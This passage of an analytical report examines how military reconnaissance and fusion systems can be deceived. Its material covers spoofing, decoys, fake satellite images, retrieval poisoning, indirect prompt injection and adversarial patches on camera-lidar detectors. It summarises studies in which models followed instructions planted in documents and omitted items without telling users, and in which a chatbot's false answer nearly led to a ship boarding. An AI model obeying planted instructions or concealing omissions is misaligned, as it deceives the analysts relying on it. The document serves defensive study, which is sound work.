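Windward calls all of this "jamming", but a jammer usually means a device that transmits noise, which leaves a receiver with no position or an erratic one. Noise alone doesn't explain why many ships appear to trace neat circles or a line towards the strait, and the Austin laboratory calls the circles spoofing. Windward's counts therefore cover ships with wrong or missing positions, whatever the cause.

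| Cause | What happens on board | Usual trace on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The receiver loses the satellite signals | Gaps, or many ships bunched at one point |
| Navigation spoofing | The receiver accepts a false position | Many ships displaced at once, often in similar shapes |
| False AIS broadcast | Navigation works, but someone transmits false data | One ship on a smooth, plausible track, or a ship that doesn't exist |
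| Faulty equipment | An antenna, cable or setting is wrong | One ship with the same error for days, in any waters |

The number of ships affected is the most useful clue. If 200 ships with equipment from different makers all show wrong positions in the same hour, 200 separate faults are very unlikely. A single misplaced ship is much harder to judge, because a crew hiding a port call and a crew with a broken antenna can leave similar tracks. Jamming and false signals can also leave overlapping traces, since one operator may jam a receiver first and then feed it false signals.

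Clear evidence of spoofing doesn't show what its target was. Many of Windward's clusters lay near military areas and damaged infrastructure, where a force might transmit false signals to turn away drones and missiles. If so, merchant ships would not be the intended targets. The false tracks still enter everyone's ship-tracking data, and a tracker that gives AIS positions nearly all the weight will follow them. None of these accounts reports that a military fusion system was deceived.

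### Decoys and false radar returns

A decoy falsifies the scene itself, and whether it works depends on which sensor observes it. An aircraft painted on the ground can look real to an overhead camera, but it has no height and gives off no engine heat. An inflatable vehicle has height and casts a shadow, but its radar echo may be weak unless it contains added metal.

The brightness of a corner reflector in a radar image rises with the fourth power of its size, so doubling each edge makes it 16 times brighter. A buoy carrying one can match the echo strength of a much larger vessel. The buoy's small size is visible only if the radar image is sharp enough. With ten-metre pixels, a 200-metre tanker is about 20 pixels long and easy to distinguish from the buoy's single bright point. A 20-metre fishing boat is only two pixels long, so the buoy may be mistaken for one.

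An adversary can also create an echo with no object behind it. A radar finds the distance to a target from the delay $\tau$ between pulse and echo:

$$R = \frac{c\,\tau}{2}.$$

A device that receives a radar's pulse and sends back a copy one microsecond late appears to be 150 metres further away than it is. The radar checks that an echo has the same form as the pulse it sent, and a good copy passes this check for the same reason that a consistent set of navigation signals does. Deceiving an imaging radar is harder because the copies have to stay synchronized over many pulses as the satellite or aircraft moves.

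*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), a maritime study, found that an attacker could fool a basic fusion system with a small decoy, such as a buoy, that showed up on both radar and camera, and well-placed false AIS messages that gave the decoy an identity. A later section describes the study in detail.

There is little reliable public evidence on decoys in the Iran war, and one popular story about them is false. A satellite image that circulated in March 2026 supposedly showed a US strike on fighter jets painted on the ground at an Iranian base. Islam, in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, traced it to Google's AI tools. An AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026) adds that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish.

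### Fabricated satellite images

The best-documented fake of the war came from the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper. It posted two satellite images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike, and the post drew over 950,000 views. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, dated 10 February 2025, with vehicles parked in the same positions. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* separately found buildings at the top and bottom of the second image that were missing from the first. Google's detection tool also found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images its AI generates.

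Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images show damage there. Two missiles had also struck the base in Qatar that the post was supposed to show. A system that checked the fake against other reports could have found good evidence of an attack at either base and treated the image as confirmed. Those reports would support the claim that Iran struck the base, but not the claim that the radar was destroyed, which is the one that matters to someone planning an air defence route.

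Public fact-checks give little idea of how often software catches such images. DW reports that a tool called ImageWhisperer rated another fake, of burning oil fields in Qatar, as probably AI-generated "with 73% confidence", but that score applies only to one picture. Measuring a detection rate would require running the tool on many images known to be real or fake, then counting the fakes it misses and the real images it flags. Neither DW nor AAP reports such a test. DW warns that these tools are known to produce false positives.

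As with ship labels, most warnings may be false if fakes are rare. If one image in 100 were fake, a tool that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine images would be right in only about 15% of its warnings. An AI watermark is better evidence, because it is hard to explain unless an AI tool made at least part of the image. A missing watermark proves little, because fakes made by editing real images by hand don't have one. The analyst Brady Africk told AFP, in a report carried by Digital Journal, that some of the war's fakes looked like real images altered by hand.

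Armed forces get their most important images directly from their own or contracted satellites, and digital signatures can protect those files. Fakes from social media threaten open-source intelligence. They were harder to disprove during the war because several commercial satellite companies had restricted public access to sharp images to prevent their use in targeting. That left fewer genuine images of the same place and day for comparison.

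### How planted text reaches a summary

A language model that summarises reports usually doesn't rely only on what it learned in training. Software first searches a store of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. In a common design, a network turns each passage into a list of numbers $d$ that represents its meaning, does the same to the analyst's question to get $q$, and ranks passages by

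$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}.$$

The language model receives the question and the top few passages, perhaps five, and writes an answer from them. The ranking measures whether a passage is about the right subject, but not whether it is true.

Suppose an analyst asks what a ship loaded at its last port. If the store holds thousands of port notices but none that mentions this ship, one planted article that does will probably rank first, and the model will summarise it faithfully. Hershkovitz points out that the person who reads the summary may never see the planted source. A wrong summary can be dangerous even without an adversary. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and open-source data led analysts to think the ship was carrying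 nuclear components to Iran. The article presents this as an error and doesn't claim that anyone planted data.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early demonstration of a deliberate attack, reported success rates mostly around 90%. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains that a planted passage must rank high enough for the software to retrieve it and must also lead the model to the attacker's answer. The attackers used five passages per question, enough to fill every place if the software retrieves five. Some attempts failed because the language model that wrote the planted passages had included the correct answer in them.

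The evidence on how well this scales is mixed. The 2026 work cites a reproduction in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. This is plausible where the added documents cover the same subject and compete for the top places, but a thousand documents about other ships would not have this effect.

The simplest planted passages repeat the expected question word for word, which a filter can easily catch. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can avoid this repetition by hiding false material among harmless content, and the attack kept a strong average success rate against seven defences. Some defences that group similar passages and discard suspicious groups reduced its success, but they also discarded so much genuine material that the system became substantially less useful on questions that depend on retrieval.

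### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much damage a single planted document can do. They generated four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, then wrote 587 questions whose answers could be found in them. They removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching in at least two of four tries. Six models then answered each question ten times with an ordinary search engine and ten times with the same engine, except that one false article was placed first in the results of the first search. True articles remained available, usually several on each point, and the models could search and read for up to 100 rounds.

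GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and the accuracy of o3, o1 and GPT-4o fell similarly. The models seldom searched further when sources disagreed, and they still reported high confidence in their wrong answers. An analyst who relied on that confidence to decide which answers to check would have been misled.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The experimenters wrote each false article for the topic of the question and guaranteed it first place, while a real adversary would have to earn or buy that rank. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check sources more carefully. The test used invented worlds, so the models could not rely on what they already knew. This looks artificial, but it makes the test more relevant to reconnaissance, where a model that has to report which ships left a harbour last night cannot rely on prior knowledge either.

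### Instructions hidden in documents

A planted document can also contain instructions for the model, such as to leave a certain item out of the summary. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, exploits a weakness in the model. The model receives the analyst's request and the retrieved text as one sequence of words, and it sometimes follows an instruction in the text as if the analyst had written it.

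*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark an urgent message as read and omit it from its summary. The equivalent in reconnaissance would be a summary that leaves out one ship without indicating that anything is missing.

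Participants succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant. The paper calls its results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could watch the model's response and try again.

A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if attempts take little effort. At a rate of 0.5%, 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. An adversary that plants 200 documents in a military document store is in a worse position than this suggests, because it can't see the replies and each failed document is evidence that a defender may find.

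### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to influence language models through public text is the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites, which the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. The network almost exclusively republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) puts its 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. Both articles draw on NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

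Later work suggests that figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, in Manchester and in Bern. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site and only 1% used such a site to support a false claim. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for grouping answers that flagged a claim as disinformation with answers that repeated it. The German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

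A broader test in July 2026 supports the same conclusion. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. Google objected that the questions were rare and didn't reflect normal use.

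In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Nearly all the Pravda citations in their study came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They conclude that the problem is mainly missing information rather than manipulation. But manipulation can also create a void, because an adversary can invent an event that no reliable outlet has reason to cover. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial.

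Models do much worse on questions about such voids. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of the relevant answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning, which is often what an analyst would want. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all relevant answers.

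One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Russian state media said it had, but according to the study it had not. Mistral's eight answers ranged from "there is no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Analysts tend to ask similar questions, about small places and recent events that few people have written about. The void study is therefore probably a better guide to the risk in intelligence work than the studies of well-known falsehoods, although it covers only two models and uses questions chosen for their difficulty.

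In a small test with Claude, blocking 191 known propaganda sites kept them out of nearly all search results but did not clearly reduce agreement with false claims. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too small a difference to show any effect. Presumably the same claims were available elsewhere.

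Another Russian operation, the sanctioned Foundation to Battle Injustice, spreads its material in the same way. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, summarises a study by the British think tank Demos in which 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models served the operation's aims. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* adds that 52% rebutted its claims, and that OpenAI says the model tested is no longer in use. The models cited the operation's content through 437 different links on sites that repeated one another. A model or analyst that treated those links as separate confirmations would count the same source hundreds of times.

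## Why reliance on one source increases exposure, and when several sources do not help

If a fusion system has only one source for some fact, whoever controls that source can make the system reach any conclusion it could draw from that source. Suppose a tanker passes through the strait at night under cloud, no radar satellite is overhead, and the crew broadcasts "fishing vessel" on AIS. The software checks the message's format, registration number and speed, but only against the message itself or the ship's earlier messages, which came from the same crew. The crew could also switch the transponder off, and the picture would show open water.

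Walter and colleagues argue that an AI system making high-risk decisions should use several inputs, just as the crew on a ship's bridge uses electronic charts, their own eyes, radar, AIS, sound and voice radio. They reason that falsifying AIS, radar and camera data at the same time is much harder than falsifying one of them. Their design assumes this, and the assumption holds only if the inputs are really separate.

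### What a confidence score measures

Most classifiers report a confidence score with each answer, and it is tempting to treat a high score as a second opinion. The network computes a number $z_k$ for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Every $z_k$ comes from the same input as the answer. A score of 95% for "fishing vessel" means the input resembles training examples with that label. If the model is well calibrated, about 95 of 100 inputs with that score show fishing vessels, as long as they come from the same kind of source as the calibration data. The score does not account for the chance that somebody fabricated the input.

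Let $a$ be the probability that the input is genuine and $c$ the model's score, and assume that the conclusion is false whenever the input is fabricated. The probability that the conclusion is true is then $a \times c$. With $a = 0.8$ and $c = 0.95$, it is 76%. A better model that scored 99% would raise it only to 79%. The model can't estimate $a$, because a good forgery looks like a genuine input.

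A decoy may even receive a higher confidence score than a real target, because its builder can choose a shape and position that are easy to recognise, while a real ship may lie at an awkward angle beside a pier. Walter and colleagues conclude that model confidence gives only limited insight into attacks and is not enough to make a decision secure.

### Three sources, with and without a shared cause

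Suppose three sources each give a yes-or-no report that is false 10% of the time, and the system accepts the majority. If the sources fail independently, the majority is false when exactly two of them fail or when all three do:

$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.$$

The majority is therefore false 2.8% of the time, less than a third as often as a single source.

Now suppose that half of each source's failures come from a shared cause that corrupts all three at once. The shared cause is present 5% of the time. In the other 95%, each source fails on its own at some rate $q$, and its total must still be 10%:

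$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10, \qquad q \approx 0.0526.$$

The majority is false whenever the shared cause is present, and otherwise when at least two sources fail on their own:

$$0.05 + 0.95\,\big[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\big] \approx 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0080 \approx 0.058.$$

Each source's reliability is unchanged, but the majority is now false 5.8% of the time, about twice as often as before. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several sources fail together because they depend on the same thing. Adding more sources that share this dependence soon stops helping.

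| Number of sources | Majority false, independent failures | Majority false, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

A shared cause also makes agreement less informative. When three sources agree, they are all wrong about once in 730 times if their failures are independent, but about once in 17 with the shared cause. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore underestimate the risk of error in a unanimous report by a factor of about 40. In the shared case, 87% of false majorities are unanimous, so there is usually no dissenting source to prompt a second check.

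### The cost of corrupting enough sources

These percentages describe accidental errors. An adversary chooses when to act and which sources to corrupt, so a source that has been right on 999 days out of 1,000 may be wrong on the day the adversary acts. A better measure is how hard it would be to corrupt enough sources to change the conclusion.

For a majority of three, an adversary needs the two cheapest. Suppose, in invented units, that a false AIS message costs 1, a convincing radar decoy 20, and a dummy ship that also fools a camera 60. A system that relies on AIS alone costs 1 to deceive, while one that takes a majority of all three costs 21. In general, if source $i$ costs $c_i$ and the adversary needs $m$ sources, the price is

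$$\min_{S:\,|S|=m}\ \sum_{i\in S} c_i,$$

where $S$ is any set of $m$ sources, unless a shared cause offers a cheaper way. If the radar classifier learned its ship types from AIS broadcasts, a fleet could corrupt both sources by broadcasting a false type for a year. If that cost 5, the price of deceiving the majority would fall from 21 to 5.

Nobody publishes real prices, and a defender can at best estimate their order. The sum also leaves out coordination. A decoy has to be where the false AIS message places it, at the right time. But an adversary may already have paid for part of the attack. A force that transmits false navigation signals to protect a base from drones also corrupts the positions that nearby ships report, at no extra cost.

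### Shared causes in reconnaissance

Satellite navigation is probably the most widespread shared cause of error. False signals can shift the positions that drones, AIS and listening stations report. If a drone and a ship both report positions shifted in the same direction, their agreement will look like confirmation. A coastal radar on a surveyed site measures distance and direction from a known point, so it could reveal the shift.

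A commercial supplier can have the same effect. An armed force might buy satellite photographs under one contract and a list of detected ships under another, without realising that one company produced both from the same images. An intruder in that company's network, or a fault in its mapping software, would affect both products. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* warns that poisoned data rarely stays within one military system, because civilian and military users mix, reuse and share datasets. The warning is mainly about harm to civilians, but sharing also allows one corrupted civilian dataset to reach several military models.

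INSS lists pre-trained models among the targets of data poisoning. If three teams fine-tune the same downloaded model, all three detectors may inherit the same backdoor, even if each team collected its own images. Whether each detector keeps the backdoor would depend on how much its team retrains it. Detectors built from different base models may also share weaknesses, as RAND's experiment with substitute models suggested.

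Shared assumptions are harder to find by tracing files. *Exploiting the Integrated ISR Systems of the Future* (Simpson, 2020) describes a planned design in which separate algorithms process images, text and signals, another fuses their outputs, and a last one recommends a response. Simpson, an Australian air force officer, points out that no real data exists for future wars, so developers will probably train such systems on simulations built from intelligence assessments of the enemy. If an assessment is wrong, the image, text and signals models could all learn the same mistake. The paper is an opinion piece about a future system, but the risk it describes applies to any set of models trained on one simulation.

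In open-source text, the shared cause is usually a single original report. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* covered the near-boarding mentioned in the previous section. All three relay one CNN report, which relied on four anonymous people. Software that counted articles would treat that one report as three confirmations.

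The incident involved a similar problem. According to Hindustan Times, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, then used AI again to put the chatbot's false answer about the cargo into the standard format. The Maritime Executive reports that military aircraft were already airborne when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation. The chatbot had drawn on both open-source material and intercepted signals, so a commander could easily have thought that two sources agreed about the cargo, when the claim came from a single chatbot answer.

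### Estimates that return to their sender

Military networks pass around estimates as well as raw data, and this can make one observation look like many. Suppose a drone places an anchored ship at kilometre 10 of a channel, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre and therefore a variance of 1. It sends the estimate to a command post that has no data of its own, and the post sends it back. If the drone's software treats the reply as independent, it adds the inverses of the two variances and gets

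$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{1}, \qquad P = 0.5.$$

If the drone and the post repeat the exchange with each updated estimate, the claimed variance halves every time. After five rounds it is 1/32 of its original value, giving a standard deviation of about 177 metres. Since no one has observed the ship again, the actual error is still typically a kilometre.

Suppose the ship is really at kilometre 13, and a radar reports it there with a standard deviation of 500 metres. Before the repeats, this report is 2.7 standard deviations from the drone's estimate, allowing for both errors. A tracker that rejects anything beyond three would accept the report and move its estimate to kilometre 12.4. After five rounds of repeats, the same report is 5.7 standard deviations away, so the tracker discards it. An adversary would therefore have to plant the false position only once, because the network's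 own repeats would then lead the tracker to reject the correct report.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) compares this process to the spread of a rumour. The loop is obvious with two stations but hard to trace in a large network. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, write that when many participants process and exchange estimates, it quickly becomes impossible to tell which sensor supplied which information. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds that estimates can also be related because they start from the same map or prior estimate. It recommends that, where possible, stations exchange only what each new measurement changed instead of their full estimates.

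It also recommends checking whether errors are as small as the software estimates. The software squares the difference between each new report and its predicted value, then divides by the variance it calculated for that difference. Over many reports, this ratio should average 1. In the example, after five rounds the software calculates a variance of 0.25 + 0.03, but the true figure is 0.25 + 1, so independent radar reports would produce an average ratio of about 4.4. The check has to include the reports that the tracker rejected, since those contain most of the evidence. It also needs independent reports, because reports that repeat the drone's own estimate would match it exactly.

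### Covariance intersection

If engineers know the correlation between the errors in two estimates, they can account for it when combining the estimates. When each error has variance 1 and their correlation is $r$, the best combination has variance $(1+r)/2$. This is 0.5 when the errors are independent and 1 when they are identical, in which case the second estimate adds nothing.

Usually nobody knows $r$. Julier and Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection for this situation. In one dimension, it combines estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$, with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, as

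$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad \hat x = P\left(\frac{\omega\,\hat x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,\hat x_2}{P_2}\right), \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1.$$

Ordinary fusion uses the same formulas but gives both estimates a weight of 1. Here the weights add up to 1, so the information in the combined estimate is only a weighted average of the information in the two. Software usually chooses the $\omega$ that makes $P$ smallest.

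*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) gives an example that combines two estimates, each with a variance of 1. The calculated variance is 0.5 with ordinary fusion and 1 with covariance intersection. If the drone and the command post used covariance intersection in their exchange, the calculated variance would stay at 1 after any number of rounds.

The guarantee follows from the worst case, in which the two errors always move together. The standard deviation of the result is then at most $P\,(\omega/\sqrt{P_1} + (1-\omega)/\sqrt{P_2})$. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

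$$\text{true variance} \le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{P_1}} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{P_2}}\right)^2 \le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}\right) = P.$$

Covariance intersection is so cautious that it can waste good data. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, two estimates have variances of 1 and 4, and the smallest $P$ comes from $\omega = 1$. The software therefore keeps the better estimate and ignores the other, whereas ordinary fusion would correctly give a variance of 0.8 if the estimates were independent. The method gains more in two dimensions. Suppose one sensor has variance 1 along the channel and 100 across it, and another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of about 2 in both directions, a large improvement on either sensor, though ordinary fusion would calculate about 1.

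*State Estimation* (2026) criticises the method for treating all data as fully correlated and so ignoring any independent information in the sources. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that the method gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown, but note that it may not for three or more.

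Covariance intersection prevents a network from counting the same information twice, but it does not detect false data. For a defender, its most important limit is that its guarantee depends on the error claimed for each input. Forsling and colleagues state that the claimed variance must be no smaller than the true one. A false AIS position breaks this condition. If its claimed error is 10 metres and the radar's is 500, covariance intersection in one dimension gives AIS all the weight and discards the radar.

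### Curveball

People make the same mistake without software. Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi asylum seeker who arrived in Munich in November 1999. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he told Germany's foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans passed their reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which passed them to the CIA. The CIA never spoke to him and worked from translations of German texts, although he had given his account in English and Arabic.

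The DIA distributed almost 100 reports from the source known as Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, which describes a presidential commission's findings. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that other sources had corroborated Curveball's eyewitness account of mobile weapons plants. The three other sources had each supplied a single report on the plants. One later withdrew his claim. The DIA had labelled another a fabricator nine months before Powell spoke but had not recalled his report, so analysts kept using it. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of a mobile weapons programme.

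A hundred reports from one man can mislead an analyst who treats them as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the analyst starts with a 1% belief in the mobile plants and considers each report only 1.1 times as likely if they exist as if they don't. If the reports were independent, a hundred of them would multiply the odds by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and raise the belief to over 99%. But once the man has decided to tell the story, his later reports add little. If he is twice as likely to tell it when the plants exist as when they don't, the belief should rise only to about 2%.

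Each agency also relied on checks that another had not made. The DIA saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to judge the source. The analysts found the story technically plausible and consistent with what they already believed about Iraq, but they could not test whether he was telling the truth. CIA officials still dispute who heard of the German service's doubts before the speech. Prados finds the denials by the agency's two most senior officials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

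Independent evidence contradicted Curveball. Images of one site showed a wall across the path that the mobile plants had supposedly used. Analysts discounted the images, suggesting that Iraq might have built a temporary wall to deceive them. Later, when US forces found two trailers in Iraq, Curveball looked at photographs and picked out parts like those he had described. This apparent confirmation also came from Curveball himself, and investigators concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen.

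Software could have grouped his reports under one code name and counted them as one source. Agencies can do this without revealing who the source is. Getting analysts to take the wall seriously would have been much harder.

### When an added source is a new way in

A serious objection to collecting more sources is that more data makes a military AI system more exposed as well as more useful, as Homeland Security Newswire argues. If each source has an independent chance $p$ of being corrupt in a given year, the chance that at least one of $n$ sources is corrupt is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.1%, this chance is 0.1% for one source and 16% for 179, the number Maven used in 2024. How much this matters depends on what an adversary can do with one corrupt source.

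The objection clearly holds when a source can affect more than its own contribution. A malicious file may give an intruder access to the whole network, and hidden instructions in one document may change how a language model summarises all the others. The objection also holds when software gives a source more weight because of its stated precision. At the costs used earlier, an attacker spends 20 to create a false position in a radar-only track. If engineers add AIS and weight each report by its stated error, the attacker can do the same for 1 by sending a false AIS message that passes the tracker's checks.

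Under a simple majority, the effect depends on which sources the defender adds.

| Sources with equal votes, and their costs | Cheapest majority | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| AIS (1), radar (20), camera (60) | AIS and radar | 21 |
| The same, plus two news sites (2 each) | AIS and both sites | 5 |
| The same original three, plus two independent sensors (30 each) | AIS, radar and one new sensor | 51 |

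Using two news sites as sources cuts the cost of deceiving this system to a quarter, even if both sites are usually right, whereas using two independent sensors more than doubles it. The defender can still use the sites as leads, for example to decide where to point a camera, without counting them as confirmation. An adversary could then waste camera time with false stories, but could not get a false ship confirmed with text alone.

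## How models that combine sources can be deceived

When a system counts votes from three sources, an adversary who corrupts one source changes one vote. In a model that combines features from several sensors, training determines how much each sensor influences the answer. Engineers often neither choose nor know how much influence each sensor has, and one corrupted sensor may be enough to change the answer.

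### Why a trained model may rely on one sensor

Suppose a model looks for ships in a camera image and a radar image of the same water. In the simplest design it adds a camera term and a radar term and turns the sum into a probability:

$$z = w_c\,c + w_r\,r, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The camera feature $c$ and the radar feature $r$ are positive for signs of a ship and negative for signs of open water, and training finds their weights, $w_c$ and $w_r$. When a training example contains a ship, each training step raises the radar weight in proportion to $(1-p)\,r$, where $p$ is the model's estimated probability of a ship. At the start $p$ is 50%, so the increase is proportional to $0.5\,r$. If most of the training images come from clear days, the camera features are easy to learn from and $w_c$ grows quickly. Once the camera term alone brings $p$ to 99%, the increase in the radar weight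 is proportional to only $0.01\,r$, which is fifty times smaller. The radar weight may then stay low even if radar alone could have detected the ships.

Suppose, after training, a model's camera term is +4 for a clear ship and −4 for clear water, and its radar term is +1 or −1.

| Camera image | Radar image | $z$ | Probability of a ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the ship | Shows the ship | 5 | 99.3% |
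| Shows the ship | Altered to resemble water | 3 | 95.3% |
| Missing | Shows the ship | 1 | 73.1% |
| Altered to resemble water | Shows the ship | −3 | 4.7% |

An attack on the camera defeats this model even though the radar data is correct, and does far more harm than losing the camera.

Real networks mix the features over many layers. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, use a small example to show what this does to clean data. Each fused feature $f_i$ is a weighted sum of camera features and features from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If an attacker changes one camera feature by $\Delta$, then

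$$f_i' = f_i + w_{i,1}\,\Delta \quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $w_{i,1}$ is the weight of that camera feature in $f_i$. Every fused feature with a non-zero weight changes, so the later layers never receive the lidar evidence on its own.

### A patch that affects only the camera

Cheng and colleagues tested this on six self-driving-car detectors that combine camera and lidar data. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model, left the lidar data untouched, and tried to make the detectors miss objects. The work predates 2025 and concerns road vehicles, so it is indirect evidence about reconnaissance.

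The researchers first found where in the image each detector was vulnerable. A program searched for changes that lowered the detection scores, with a penalty for every area it altered, so that only the most sensitive areas remained. Four detectors were sensitive mainly where there were cars and people, and the other two were sensitive across the whole scene, including empty road. The researchers then designed patches based on these results, some for the road surface and some for the target object, and tested them on 375 frames of recorded driving. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

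| Patch | What the researchers measured | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, first detector sensitive everywhere | mAP, all objects | 0.824 | 0.353 |
| On the road, second detector sensitive everywhere | mAP, all objects | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| On the target, average of all six | Detection score of the target | 0.728 | 0.156 |
| On the target, average of all six | mAP, other objects | 0.954 | 0.955 |

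The road patch changed the mAP of the other four detectors by less than 2%. The patch on the target worked against all six and left the rest of the scene intact, so nothing else in the output would have suggested a fault. Adding lidar helped only a little. The same kind of patch cut the target's score by an average of 79% on the fused detectors, compared with 90% on a detector that used only cameras.

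These detectors did not rely mainly on the camera. In its developers' tests, one of them scores 0.699 with both sensors and 0.692 when trained on lidar alone, so the camera adds about 1%. A patch visible only to the camera still cut the target's score by 83%. For the detector in the first row of the table, leaving out the camera lowers mAP by about 4%, while the road patch lowered it by 57%. The comparison is rough because the test images differ, but the gap is very large.

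A likely reason is that accuracy tests contain only ordinary images. Suppose the camera term in the ship model normally stays between −1 and +1, so it seldom decides the answer. If an optimised patch can push it to −8, the camera term will outweigh a radar term of +4. So even if removing a sensor lowers accuracy by only 1%, an attacker may still be able to use that sensor to change the answer. Engineers can check this by attacking each sensor in turn.

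Evidence from physical tests is more limited. Cheng and colleagues photographed three volunteers standing where pedestrians stood in a recorded scene, with and without a printed patch of 2 by 2.5 metres on the ground. They inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames, keeping the original lidar data. The patch lowered the average detection score from 0.672 to 0.217, but no lidar scanned the patch or the volunteers, and the researchers did not test a complete vehicle. A larger road patch cut mAP by 59% from 9 metres away but by only 0.3% from 10 metres, because it covered fewer pixels at the greater distance, as with patches seen from the air.

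The team traced the whole-scene weakness to the type of image network. Both vulnerable detectors used a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. When the researchers retrained one with a network that works on small neighbourhoods of pixels, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. That change would make patches on empty ground less useful, but patches on the object would probably still work, as they did against the four detectors whose sensitive areas were already close to the objects.

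In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a similar weakness in a model that combines colour and thermal images, a pairing also used on drones. Gradient attacks on just one of the two sensors misled the model. The attacks were digital and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

### One printed object for two sensors

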